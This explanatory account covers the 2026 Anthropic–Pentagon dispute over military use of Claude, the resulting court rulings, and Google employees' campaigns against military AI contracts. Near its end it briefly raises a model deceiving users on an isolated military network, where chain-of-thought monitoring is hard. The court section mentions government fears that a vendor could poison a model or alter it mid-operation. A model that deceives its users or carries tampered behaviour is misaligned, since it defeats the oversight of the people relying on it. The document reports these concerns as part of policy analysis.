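# The July 2026 debate over AI in war after the release of the Anthropic-Pentagon emails

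## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and what the emails showed

In the winter of 2025–26 the AI company Anthropic negotiated with the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) over how the military could use Anthropic's model, Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two red lines. It would not allow the Pentagon to use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted a contract that permitted "all lawful uses", with no further exceptions. The talks broke down at the end of February 2026. President Donald Trump then told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a formal label that barred those products from defense work. Anthropic took the government to court.

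On 30 June 2026, a filing in that litigation made public the emails in which the two sides had argued over the limits. In the following weeks, scholars and columnists wrote a good deal about how the United States should use AI to deter and fight wars. Several were responding to an encyclical by the Pope or a company's military contract rather than to the emails. But the dispute had already raised the practical question of whether anyone outside the government should be able to refuse the military a use of AI that the law permits.

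### Degrees of human control

A good part of the disagreement comes from people using the phrase "autonomous weapon" loosely. A fully autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Israel's Harpy drone is an old example. Its crew launches it toward an area, where it circles until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into it without anyone approving that particular target.

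With a human "in the loop", a person must approve each attack, as when the crew of a remotely piloted drone decides whether to fire at a truck. With a human "on the loop", the weapon can attack without approval while a person watches and can stop it. The rapid-fire guns that protect warships from incoming missiles work this way in their automatic mode, because a sailor could not give the order fast enough.

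A decision-support system finds, ranks or proposes targets and leaves the decision to attack to people. One example is software that sorts a week of satellite images and lists probable missile depots for an officer. Claude's use in the war with Iran apparently also fits this description. Fortune (2026) reported in March that the military continued to use Anthropic's technology in the war while AI helped it identify potential targets quickly.

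### The tests of just war theory

The moral arguments in the debate draw on just war theory, which sets out when a state may go to war and how it may fight. Catholic thinkers shaped much of that theory, and a group of Catholic theologians and ethicists filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

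Some of the tests apply to the decision to go to war. The war must have a just cause, such as repelling an invasion. A legitimate authority, such as a government, must make the decision, and a general may not make it alone. The intention must match the cause, so an army that goes in to stop a massacre may not stay to annex the province. War must be the last resort, which rules out bombing while a deal on inspections is still within reach. It must have a reasonable chance of success, and a hopeless uprising that would only add to the dead does not meet this test. The expected harm must also be in proportion to the good, so a skirmish that killed two border guards does not justify a full invasion.

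Other tests govern the fighting itself. Distinction forbids attacks on civilians, so a gunner may fire at a tank but not at the bus of civilians behind it. Proportionality allows some unintended harm to civilians, but not harm out of scale with the military gain. A commander may not bring down a full apartment block to kill one sniper. Necessity forbids force that the military aim does not require. If blocking one road would cut off a garrison, an army may not shell the surrounding town instead. Autonomous weapons raise their hardest questions under distinction and proportionality, because someone has to apply those tests to a particular target at a particular moment, and no person does so unless we count the commander who launched the weapon an hour earlier.

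### From a contract to an ultimatum

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) is the fullest record of the dispute. Judge Rita Lin issued it on 27 August in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits. She ruled for the company and interpreted motives in its favor, but her chronology is based mostly on facts that neither side disputed.

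American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers was looser than its commercial one, and by January 2026 it allowed uses such as analyzing foreign intelligence and mounting offensive cyber operations. It had always prohibited the two red-line uses, but Anthropic could neither see what the Pentagon did with the model nor block it by technical means. Nobody at the Pentagon seems to have regarded the restrictions as a danger at the time. While they were in force, the department's security agency granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after eighteen months of vetting.

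The dispute began in fall 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, an internal Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing Claude to be used "for all lawful uses". Anthropic conceded most points but refused to concede two.

The dispute worsened in early December over a hypothetical in which hypersonic missiles were flying toward American soil and Anthropic's models could help stop them. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the answer from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outraged Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering who was handling the talks. Michael later described what was probably the same conversation in a court declaration. He stated that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's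 leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a red line. He came to describe this as a demand for an "approval role" in operations. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage limits themselves. Both men may have been sincere, since a vendor can regard such a clause as flexible while an officer worries about having to phone the company during an attack.

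On 9 January 2026 Hegseth instructed the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". This probably left Michael little room to negotiate. The same month, Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and he made the same argument in a newspaper interview on 12 February.

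Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it did not accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory" (Fortune, 2026) because one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it.

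On 26 February, Anthropic turned down what the Pentagon had called its "best and final" offer (Nolan, 2026, *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a 'liar' with a 'God complex'*). Amodei wrote that the company "cannot in good conscience accede" to the demand. O'Brien and Toropin (2026), in *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards*, took this statement as the point where the talks reached an impasse.

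At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline had passed, Trump posted an order on Truth Social for every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the department to designate the company. He added that no business working with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, a ban that the government later conceded had no basis in statute. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

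### The emails, January to March 2026

*Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic's Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart* (Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban, 2026) brought the emails to wide notice when it appeared in the Wall Street Journal on 2 July, two days after the filing. The emails fill roughly the first 46 pages of the administrative record, the documents the government had to use to justify its decision to the California court.

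Michael opened the year's talks with a message on 14 January. There had been no progress for several weeks, partly because Amodei had been ill in December. Michael wrote that he was "hoping that we are closer to engaging with your revised POV" (The Next Web, *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart*, 2026). The wording is friendly, and it implies that Anthropic was the side that would revise its position.

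Amodei answered the next day with a detailed account of the guardrails he wanted, which he presented as an engineer's advice about a product. He wrote that the proposals "arise from our understanding of how these particular models behave", including their failure modes, and said he did not want to second-guess the military on its operations. This argument is narrower than the one in his January essay, which warned of totalitarianism. It is also easier for a defense official to accept, since weapons makers tell their customers what their products cannot safely do.

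Michael rejected it, calling the guardrails "just not workable" and offering Anthropic "one more chance to align on core principles". Amodei had also tried to separate defensive weapons from offensive ones, but Michael wrote that the military saw "no distinction". He had a point. A missile battery that guards an airfield also protects the bombers that take off from it, and a contract that depended on the word "defensive" would invite a dispute over almost every system. But Amodei was worried about what happens when a model makes a mistake, and that does depend on the setting. A gun firing at a missile over open sea could kill the wrong person in far fewer ways than a drone hunting for fighters in a city. In the lines that have circulated, neither man went into that much detail.

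In another message, Michael asked Anthropic to trust the Pentagon and its principle of all lawful use cases, and mentioned "the threat environment". The government's lawyers later offered the message as proof that the department had already lost trust in Anthropic during the talks. Judge Lin pointed out that the message was about Anthropic's trust in the department, not the department's trust in Anthropic.

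By February the press was reporting the dispute. Amodei and Michael complained to each other about the "noise", and Amodei also complained about public statements by "senior administration officials". Late on Sunday 15 February, Amodei replied to a message that Michael had sent after a meeting. Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026) reproduces the opening of the reply, in which Amodei thanks Michael and offers clarifications because "some of our intent may have gotten lost" in the exchange of legal language. At least in writing, Amodei was still treating the dispute as a drafting problem nine days before the ultimatum.

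When the Pentagon sent a text based on "all lawful uses", Amodei objected that it seemed to "completely remove our redlines" and that American law permits some domestic surveillance. The Next Web dates this message to the day before the designation, which could mean 26 February, the day before Hegseth's post, or 2 March, the day before his formal determination. The second date would fit what followed. On the morning of 4 March, after the determination had been signed, Michael wrote to Amodei that he had gone through the latest draft with his lawyers and "I think we are very close here."

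Anthropic had released that last email in a filing months before the others came out. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in March that many people at the company or advising Amodei believed they had been very close to a deal. But Fortune (2026) reported that Michael posted publicly, around the time the designation became known, that there was "no active" negotiation with Anthropic. At the time, Amodei was describing productive conversations over the previous several days.

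The emails show a civil, fairly technical disagreement about contract terms. The government's record contains no mention of Anthropic as a possible security risk until the dispute reached the newspapers. This helped Anthropic in court, but it does not settle who was right about the terms, and Michael took the same position in private as in public. The Next Web also noted that, according to financial disclosures, he had held stock in xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, which is more relevant to his motives than to his argument.

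### What "all lawful uses" would have allowed

The Pentagon said publicly that it did not want the uses Anthropic had forbidden. Its spokesman Sean Parnell wrote in a 26 February post, reproduced by Finviz, that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. On this view, the law already set these limits, and the Pentagon objected on principle to a company dictating how the military makes operational decisions. Michael told Pirate Wires that both of Anthropic's concerns were "red herrings".

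If the Pentagon had no such plans, it would have given up little by adding a sentence to rule them out, and Anthropic's critics have to explain why it would not write one. The best explanation is that the two sides meant different things by mass surveillance. Parnell used the term for something the law forbids, while Amodei was thinking of something it allows. The government may buy data that is on public sale, and he feared that AI could transcribe, interpret and combine it into a picture of the attitudes and loyalties of many or most citizens. He wrote in his emails that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". He also worried that Claude might gather more about Americans than its user had intended. A contract for all lawful uses would permit the analysis of purchased data that Amodei feared, and Parnell's assurance does not cover it. Michael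 responded to Pirate Wires that AI companies buy databases and scrape the internet themselves, asking "isn't that what you guys do?" This has some force as a charge of hypocrisy but is weaker as an answer to Amodei's concern, because a company that trains a chatbot on someone's posts cannot arrest or investigate that person.

Anthropic objected to lethal autonomous warfare because it held that Claude could not yet carry it out reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might cause. The objection had little to do with legality, since a model may be unable to perform even a lawful task reliably. The Pentagon could answer that it tests every model before putting it into service and can judge fitness for combat better than the vendor can. That is a serious answer, but it does not address what happens when the vendor knows of a defect that the tests miss.

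The red lines were also weaker than either side's public language suggested, because they were promises in a contract. If the Pentagon had broken one, Anthropic might never have learned of it, and it could not have switched the model off.

### Two designations and two courts

Michael made the government's case for the designation in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behavior during an operation if the company felt the military had crossed a red line. In his view, the Pentagon would then be running a "black box" controlled by a hostile party. He wrote that Anthropic's risk level had risen as the company insisted on its terms and became "increasingly hostile" through the press.

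Hegseth acted under two different laws, which caused much of the confusion in press coverage. Anthropic (2026) distinguished them in its appeal brief. One designation came under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which dates from a 2010 act and lets the secretary exclude suppliers from sensitive national security systems. The other came under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which the government has rarely used, according to Notice & Comment. On 9 March Anthropic challenged the first designation, along with Trump's and Hegseth's posts, in the federal district court for Northern California, and the second in the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit.

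| Date in 2026 | Court | At issue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Northern California | § 3252 designation and the two posts | Preliminary injunction for Anthropic |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | § 4713 designation | Refusal to suspend it during the case |
| 27 August | Northern California | § 3252 designation and the two posts | Final ruling for Anthropic on nearly every claim |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | § 4713 designation | Designation upheld, 2–1 |
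| 13 October | D.C. Circuit | § 4713 designation | Anthropic's request for a rehearing |

The March injunction stopped the government from carrying out the first designation and the orders in the posts. Judge Lin called the government's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". She did not require the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic or keep using Claude.

No court reversed that injunction, though The Next Web reported in July that an appeals court had done so in April. The government appealed it to the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, and both sides then asked that court to put the appeal on hold. The April order came from the D.C. Circuit in the other case, and its text, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), concerns only § 4713. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial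 harm to a single private company" against having a court manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active war. They left the second designation in force while they considered it and agreed to hear the case quickly.

By then, retired senior officers, former service secretaries, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google had filed briefs in Washington supporting Anthropic.

#### The August ruling in California

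Judge Lin's final ruling rejected the government's case on both the facts and the law. Once Claude is on a Pentagon system, Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut it down, so Michael's main fear, that the company could interfere with a deployed model, was groundless. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new version before using it. The government's lawyers stopped defending the claim and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Judge Lin replied that many software vendors could in theory do the same, and that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

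That left distrust, which she traced to Anthropic's public criticism. She cited the wording of the posts, which referred to "arrogance" and "virtue-signaling", and the timing of the punishment, which came a day after Amodei's public refusal and before anyone had written the risk assessment. The government replied that it would have judged the risk the same if Anthropic had refused privately. She did not believe this, because officials had praised the product during the two years the restrictions were in place, and the government's theory of secret tampering would have applied even if Anthropic had signed.

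She also found a breach of the Fifth Amendment, because Anthropic had no notice and no chance to reply. She held that the company did not fit the statute, because Congress wrote § 3252 for the danger that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a system, not for a supplier that argues openly over contract terms. The procedure was also faulty, because Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment by the undersecretary for intelligence, and this one came from Michael, who was conducting the negotiation. Anthropic lost one main argument, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

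Some reports treated the ruling as the end of the dispute. CDR Salamander (2026), in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*, quoted a Reuters report that described it as "ending a months-long standoff". But Deutscher (2026), in *Court rules Pentagon can't ban Anthropic's AI models*, noted that Anthropic would also have to win in Washington before the ban was lifted.

#### The September ruling in Washington

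Anthropic lost in the D.C. Circuit. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that Claude's continued presence in its systems was a risk the 2018 law covers (opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The majority considered it the secretary's job to balance the risks of a new technology. Both judges had signaled that they leaned this way when they heard the case in May. "This is a fundamental black box," Rao said then, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, and Katsas worried that the model was still unpredictable. Judge Lin had reasoned that all such models are opaque, so opacity was no reason to single out one company.

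Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Constantin's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), she wrote that the law covers suppliers that might sabotage a product, extract data from it or otherwise manipulate it, and that its history concerns hostile states, whereas Anthropic was a contractor openly enforcing its own terms. CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, also criticized the majority. Its *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) objected that the ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of where they stand.

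The two rulings can both stand because they apply different statutes. The California judgment removed one designation and lifted the wider ban, but the other designation still keeps Claude out of Pentagon procurement.

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the original panel or the full D.C. Circuit. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the majority's rule gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive. On 20 November, when the request was still pending, Morse argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026) that the full court will probably take the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favored the executive.

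The Pentagon has been replacing Anthropic's models without waiting for the answer. Its chief technology officer said in September that it had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work off them and expected to move the rest by the end of that month. A presidential memo in June had addressed the fear behind Michael's memo more directly, by forbidding any vendor to disable, degrade or modify a model that troops depend on unless the government approves first.

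## Google employees and military AI, from Project Maven to the 2026 contract

News reports on Anthropic's refusal often mentioned that Google's employees had pushed their company out of Project Maven in 2018. The Pentagon had started the program in 2017 to analyze drone footage with AI, and it grew into the present Maven Smart System. People cite the episode as evidence that engineers can set limits on military AI by refusing to build it. In 2026, Google's employees tried and failed to keep the Pentagon from using Gemini, the company's main AI model, for classified work.

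### The Maven protest

Google signed its Maven contract in September 2017. The Pentagon wanted software to detect vehicles and other objects in its enormous volume of drone video and track their movements, so that analysts could do other work. Google supplied AI tools, and the Pentagon used TensorFlow, Google's free software for building machine-learning programs, according to Fortune (2018). This was decision support, since people still chose what to attack. A Google spokesperson said the technology was for "non-offensive uses only".

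Google had kept the work quiet. The Intercept (2018) published internal emails in which the sales team noted that the contract ran through a partner, ECS Federal, on terms that restricted press releases. In one email, a cloud employee worried about a story that "Google is secretly building AI weapons". Executives played down the deal, saying it was worth $9 million, but The Intercept (2018) found that they expected it to bring in $250 million a year.

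In early April 2018, employees sent an open letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, which Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* (2018) reprinted in full. They wrote that Google "should not be in the business of war" and asked Pichai to cancel Project Maven immediately and have Google adopt and enforce a public policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology".

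Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, had assured staff that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. The employees replied that this excluded only "a narrow set of direct applications", because once the military had the technology it could easily use it to assist in those tasks. They also rejected the argument that Google could take part because Microsoft and Amazon did, writing, "We cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties."

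The letter had more than 3,100 signatures when The New York Times made it public in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*. Firstpost's *Google to not renew contract with the US military for Project Maven* reported that by June more than 4,600 people had signed and at least 13 employees had resigned in protest. More than 1,000 academics signed a separate petition.

On 1 June, Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019, as Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) reported. The employees had asked for immediate cancellation. Senior defense officials attacked Google for failing to support national security while it continued to work in China. Google's break with the Pentagon set back the military's AI efforts, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon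 Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026). Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone work, according to Nolan (2026) in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*.

### The weapons pledge and its removal

Google made its second concession on 7 June 2018, when it published a set of AI principles. It said it would not pursue weapons or other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly ...". It also ruled out surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms".

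The pledge was narrower than a ban on warfare technology. In the same post, Google said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. It is not even clear that the pledge would have excluded Maven, because the principal purpose of software that labels trucks in a video is to identify trucks, although an officer may use the label to aim a missile. Castelino (2018), in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*, doubted that the principles were enough to keep the company out of similar programs. Google did, however, drop a bid for a $10 billion contract later that year because of them.

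Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis has said that the terms of the sale barred any military or intelligence use of its technology. In 2018, DeepMind, Hassabis and Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior engineers, signed a public pledge to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

On 4 February 2025, Hassabis co-authored the post in which Google dropped the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance from its principles. He later said in an interview that "nothing's changed about our principles". He had some basis for saying this, because the 2018 text also said Google would go ahead with a risky project only if the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, and the company still applies a similar test. But the employees of 2018 had asked for a clear policy so that nobody would have to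 weigh a weapons contract on its merits, and the prohibitions that served this purpose were gone.

By then Google had rebuilt much of its defense business. It won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract and later deployed Gemini to 3 million Pentagon personnel, according to The Next Web.

### The letters of February 2026

When Hegseth gave Anthropic its ultimatum, the Pentagon was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI. Employees of the two companies responded with an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". They argued that the Pentagon was using each company's fear that another would give in, and that this tactic could work only while no company knew where the others stood. They asked their leaders to "put aside their differences" and keep refusing the two uses that Anthropic had refused.

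Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) counted more than 160 signers from Google and 40 from OpenAI on the afternoon of 26 February, the day before the deadline. The total soon passed 450, almost 400 from Google, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*, and was close to 900 by 10 March. The signers' reasoning about the Pentagon's tactics was sound, but OpenAI announced its own agreement on 27 February, so the common front they wanted lasted about a day. Caitlin Kalinowski, OpenAI's head of hardware and robotics, resigned over the agreement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologized for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it.

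Labor unions and activist groups representing workers at Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, sent a second letter. They also wanted the companies to reject the Pentagon's demands, and to disclose their contracts with the immigration agencies. Bloomberg described the two letters as a sign that one company's dispute could spread across the industry.

On 9 March, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit. They wrote that punishing a leading American AI company would damage the country's competitiveness. The best-known signer was Jeff Dean, by then Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of the Gemini project. He signed in a personal capacity, but no other Google executive had gone that far in public.

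### Alex Turner's campaign inside Google

Dean signed partly because a colleague had asked him to. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, described how this happened in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), the fullest account of the 2026 dispute from inside the company. He published it on 15 July, two weeks after the release of the Anthropic emails, but he wrote it in response to Google's own contract with the Pentagon.

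In January, federal officers killed Renée Good and Alex Pretti. Turner learned that Google sold cloud services to agencies in the department responsible, and he began campaigning for the company to stop. In February, when the Pentagon pressured Anthropic, he also campaigned to keep Google from signing an "all lawful uses" agreement.

Turner had little faith in petitions, strikes or mass resignations, which he thought Google had learned to withstand after Maven. He reasoned that the company could do without a hundred ordinary engineers but not without a few of the people who led its AI work. He eventually settled on Dean, who had written publicly against mass surveillance of Americans and had signed the 2018 pledge. Turner believed Pichai would have to listen if Dean told him he would leave over a bad contract.

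To show Dean that he had support, Turner organized a petition addressed to him. The New York Times counted more than 100 signers, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines*, and Turner puts the final number at about 250. He also recruited 8 of the 18 DeepMind employees who signed the brief supporting Anthropic. On 18 March the Times reported that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven in 2018 and its researchers had now signed the brief.

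Turner also looked for help outside the company. On 25 February he attended a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI in Paris. The association's founder, Stuart Russell, had campaigned against autonomous weapons for a decade. Russell agreed to seek a statement from the association, and at the closing session he called the Pentagon's conduct an "extortion racket". The interim director promised a poll of members, but no poll or statement followed. One reason the director gave Turner was that Anthropic had already announced it would not yield. Turner found this baffling, since support is most useful to someone who has just refused. Yoshua Bengio, another prominent researcher who had endorsed international limits on autonomous weapons, declined through his office to make a statement.

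Turner brought a 25-page proposal to lunch with Dean in California on 17 March. He expected Pichai to ask what it would take to keep Dean, and thought an answer as vague as "don't sign a bad deal" would produce a bad contract with better wording. His draft prohibited autonomous targeting without human control and the untargeted profiling of people, but allowed uses such as missile defense. A review body appointed by the chief scientist would examine government contracts and could delay a deal by no more than ten days. Google's cloud division would hold two of the body's seven seats. Google's leaders could overrule the body, but any such decision would be disclosed in a yearly report to all AI staff.

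Turner wanted to make it embarrassing to ignore an objection, but he did not ask for a veto. A company with large government contracts probably would not have considered anything stronger. Dean did not take up the suggestion that he lead the review body, and Turner keeps the rest of their conversation private.

On 1 April Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They passed him to their subordinates, who liked the document but said that an answer would take months. Turner pointed out that the Pentagon's January memo gave AI contractors 180 days to accept "any lawful use", which meant a deadline of 8 July. He offered to fly to London to answer questions, but nobody replied. Other senior managers had been telling him since March not to worry, saying that the leadership shared his concerns and would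 not sign such a contract.

Much of this rests on Turner's word. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he tells readers they cannot verify his characterizations and should "weight them accordingly". He left out private conversations, including some he believes would have helped his case.

### The April contract

On 27 April, more than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked Pichai to refuse the classified contract, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). The organizers said that Google had proposed wording to bar the use of Gemini for domestic mass surveillance and for autonomous weapons without appropriate human control. Google had therefore begun by asking for terms close to Anthropic's red lines.

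The employees thought that wording would be unenforceable, since Pentagon policy forbids outsiders from imposing controls on its AI systems. They asked Google to reject all classified work, because otherwise harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them". Turner signed although he disagreed with the scope of this request, which would also have ruled out harmless classified work.

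Google signed the contract at 4 p.m. the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). It amended a $200 million agreement that already covered unclassified work, according to eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'*. Google did not announce the contract internally, and Turner learned of it from a chat group at 11:45 that night.

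The Pentagon may now use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose", and Google accepted that it has no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions. The contract says that Google's AI "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without proper human oversight and control, the two uses that Anthropic refused, and that the Pentagon "should not" use it for either. But the legal experts Nolan (2026) consulted for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* said that this wording puts no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon.

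One of them, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, noted that Google must also remove technical safeguards in the model if they prevent the government from doing something lawful. He found no such duty in the published part of OpenAI's contract. That part also seemed to guarantee that the Pentagon would avoid certain kinds of domestic surveillance, but he cautioned that unpublished clauses might undercut the guarantee.

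Google defended the agreement as ordinary and responsible. A spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that the company was "proud" to be one of many firms supporting national security (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026). The spokesperson mentioned logistics, cybersecurity, translation, fleet maintenance and the defense of critical infrastructure. They also said Google remained committed to the "consensus" against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, told staff in a memo that "staying engaged with governments" would help democracies benefit from responsible technologies, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations* (The Verge Today, 2026).

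Some evidence suggests that Google meant what it said about weapons. In February, after an internal ethics review, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. Turner gives the company credit for this but replies that a review can stop a project only when the reviewers know what the project is. The purpose of the drone contest was stated openly, whereas under the April contract an officer can use Gemini to help plan a strike without anyone at Google knowing.

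Google managers also tried to reassure staff by saying that the company was providing only "API access", meaning that the Pentagon sends requests to the model and receives answers. Turner guesses that in a classified setting the model runs on servers inside the military's network, with no connection back to Google. If he is right, Google cannot see how the Pentagon uses Gemini, just as Anthropic could not see how it used Claude.

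Turner also worries that a model deceiving its users would be harder to catch on an isolated military network than almost anywhere else. Developers look for signs of deception partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Google's specialists cannot do this on such a network, and Turner doubts that the military has trained people to do it instead. He suggests that the military develop that expertise itself, with help from the government's own AI testing center.

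The April letter had perhaps a seventh as many signatures as the Maven letter when it went to Pichai, and later grew to around a thousand. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, thought staff had less influence than in 2018 because of layoffs and because executives hoped AI could replace some engineers. She also said the company had shut down many of the internal mailing lists people once used to organize. An anonymous DeepMind researcher added that many colleagues did not know about the contract. All of this probably mattered, but so did Anthropic's example. Google could now argue that every major competitor except Anthropic had accepted the same language, and everyone had seen what the government did to Anthropic.

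### What Turner concluded about promises

Turner left Google on 9 June. He argues that signers of the 2018 pledge who stayed should explain how staying is consistent with it, openly say they no longer hold to it, or resign. Signers could reply that permitting a use is different from supporting it, since the contract does not require Google to help build an autonomous weapon. Turner answers that they are improving a model for a military that wants such weapons, after giving up any right to restrict how it uses the model, and that they are still responsible if they choose not to know about that use, because "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility". This seems right about anyone who leads the Gemini project, but harder to apply to an engineer whose work is only remotely connected to it.

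Turner is less convincing about what Dean did in private. He guesses that Dean never threatened to leave, because a threat would have produced at least some binding terms. But Hegseth had ordered "any lawful use" language into every AI contract, and Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have refused his own proposal. The contract would probably have lacked binding terms whether or not Dean made a threat. OpenAI's apparent guarantee on surveillance suggests that there was a little room to negotiate, but we can't infer from it what Dean said to Pichai. Turner argues more convincingly that Google could have walked away, and that a second refusal, from a much larger company, might have encouraged others.

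He also has a more basic disagreement with Hassabis. When DeepMind's founders tried to secure a semi-independent board, Google refused, and Hassabis came to think that such a board "probably wouldn't do the right thing" in a crisis. Hassabis decided to rely instead on trust between people and on having a seat "at the table" when safety questions came up. Google gave its staff much the same answer in the spring. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer in London, said that management encouraged staff to trust the leadership, "but it's all left very broad", according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*.

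Turner grants that a board might fail under pressure, but an executive faces the same pressure with less transparency and also has shares and friends in the company. He asks what Hassabis's seat has produced, given that the contract contains no binding concession to the employees who objected. Turner admits that Hassabis may have prevented something worse, but no outsider could know. This is a weakness of the arrangement, because staff cannot distinguish an executive who argued hard and lost from one who never argued.

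*I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (Turner, 2026), a shorter version of the essay, concludes that society "cannot rely on ethics-motivated people standing firm". Turner wants binding contracts, independent auditors, review bodies that nobody can quietly dissolve and, eventually, legislation. He treats Anthropic as the exception, a company where ethics won. Anthropic kept its promise, but the Pentagon then got models from other companies on the terms it wanted. The Pentagon was also unwilling to sign a binding contract, and of Turner's remedies, only legislation would work without its consent.

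### The resignations

When Turner published the essay, he knew of only one other person who had left over the contract, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android system. Mayrhofer had announced in June that he was leaving because management had "lost its moral compass". Collins (2026) reported in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* that he called the decision "unavoidable".

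Dean left on 5 August to found a startup with several colleagues, and he said that Pichai had tried over several meetings to keep them. Turner added a note to his essay praising Dean for honoring the pledge, but acknowledged that no public information connects the departure to the pledge. Also on 5 August, Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive and became chairman. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, Nolan (2026) connected the upheaval to DeepMind's commercial and technical troubles. Neither Dean nor Hassabis should be counted among the protesters.

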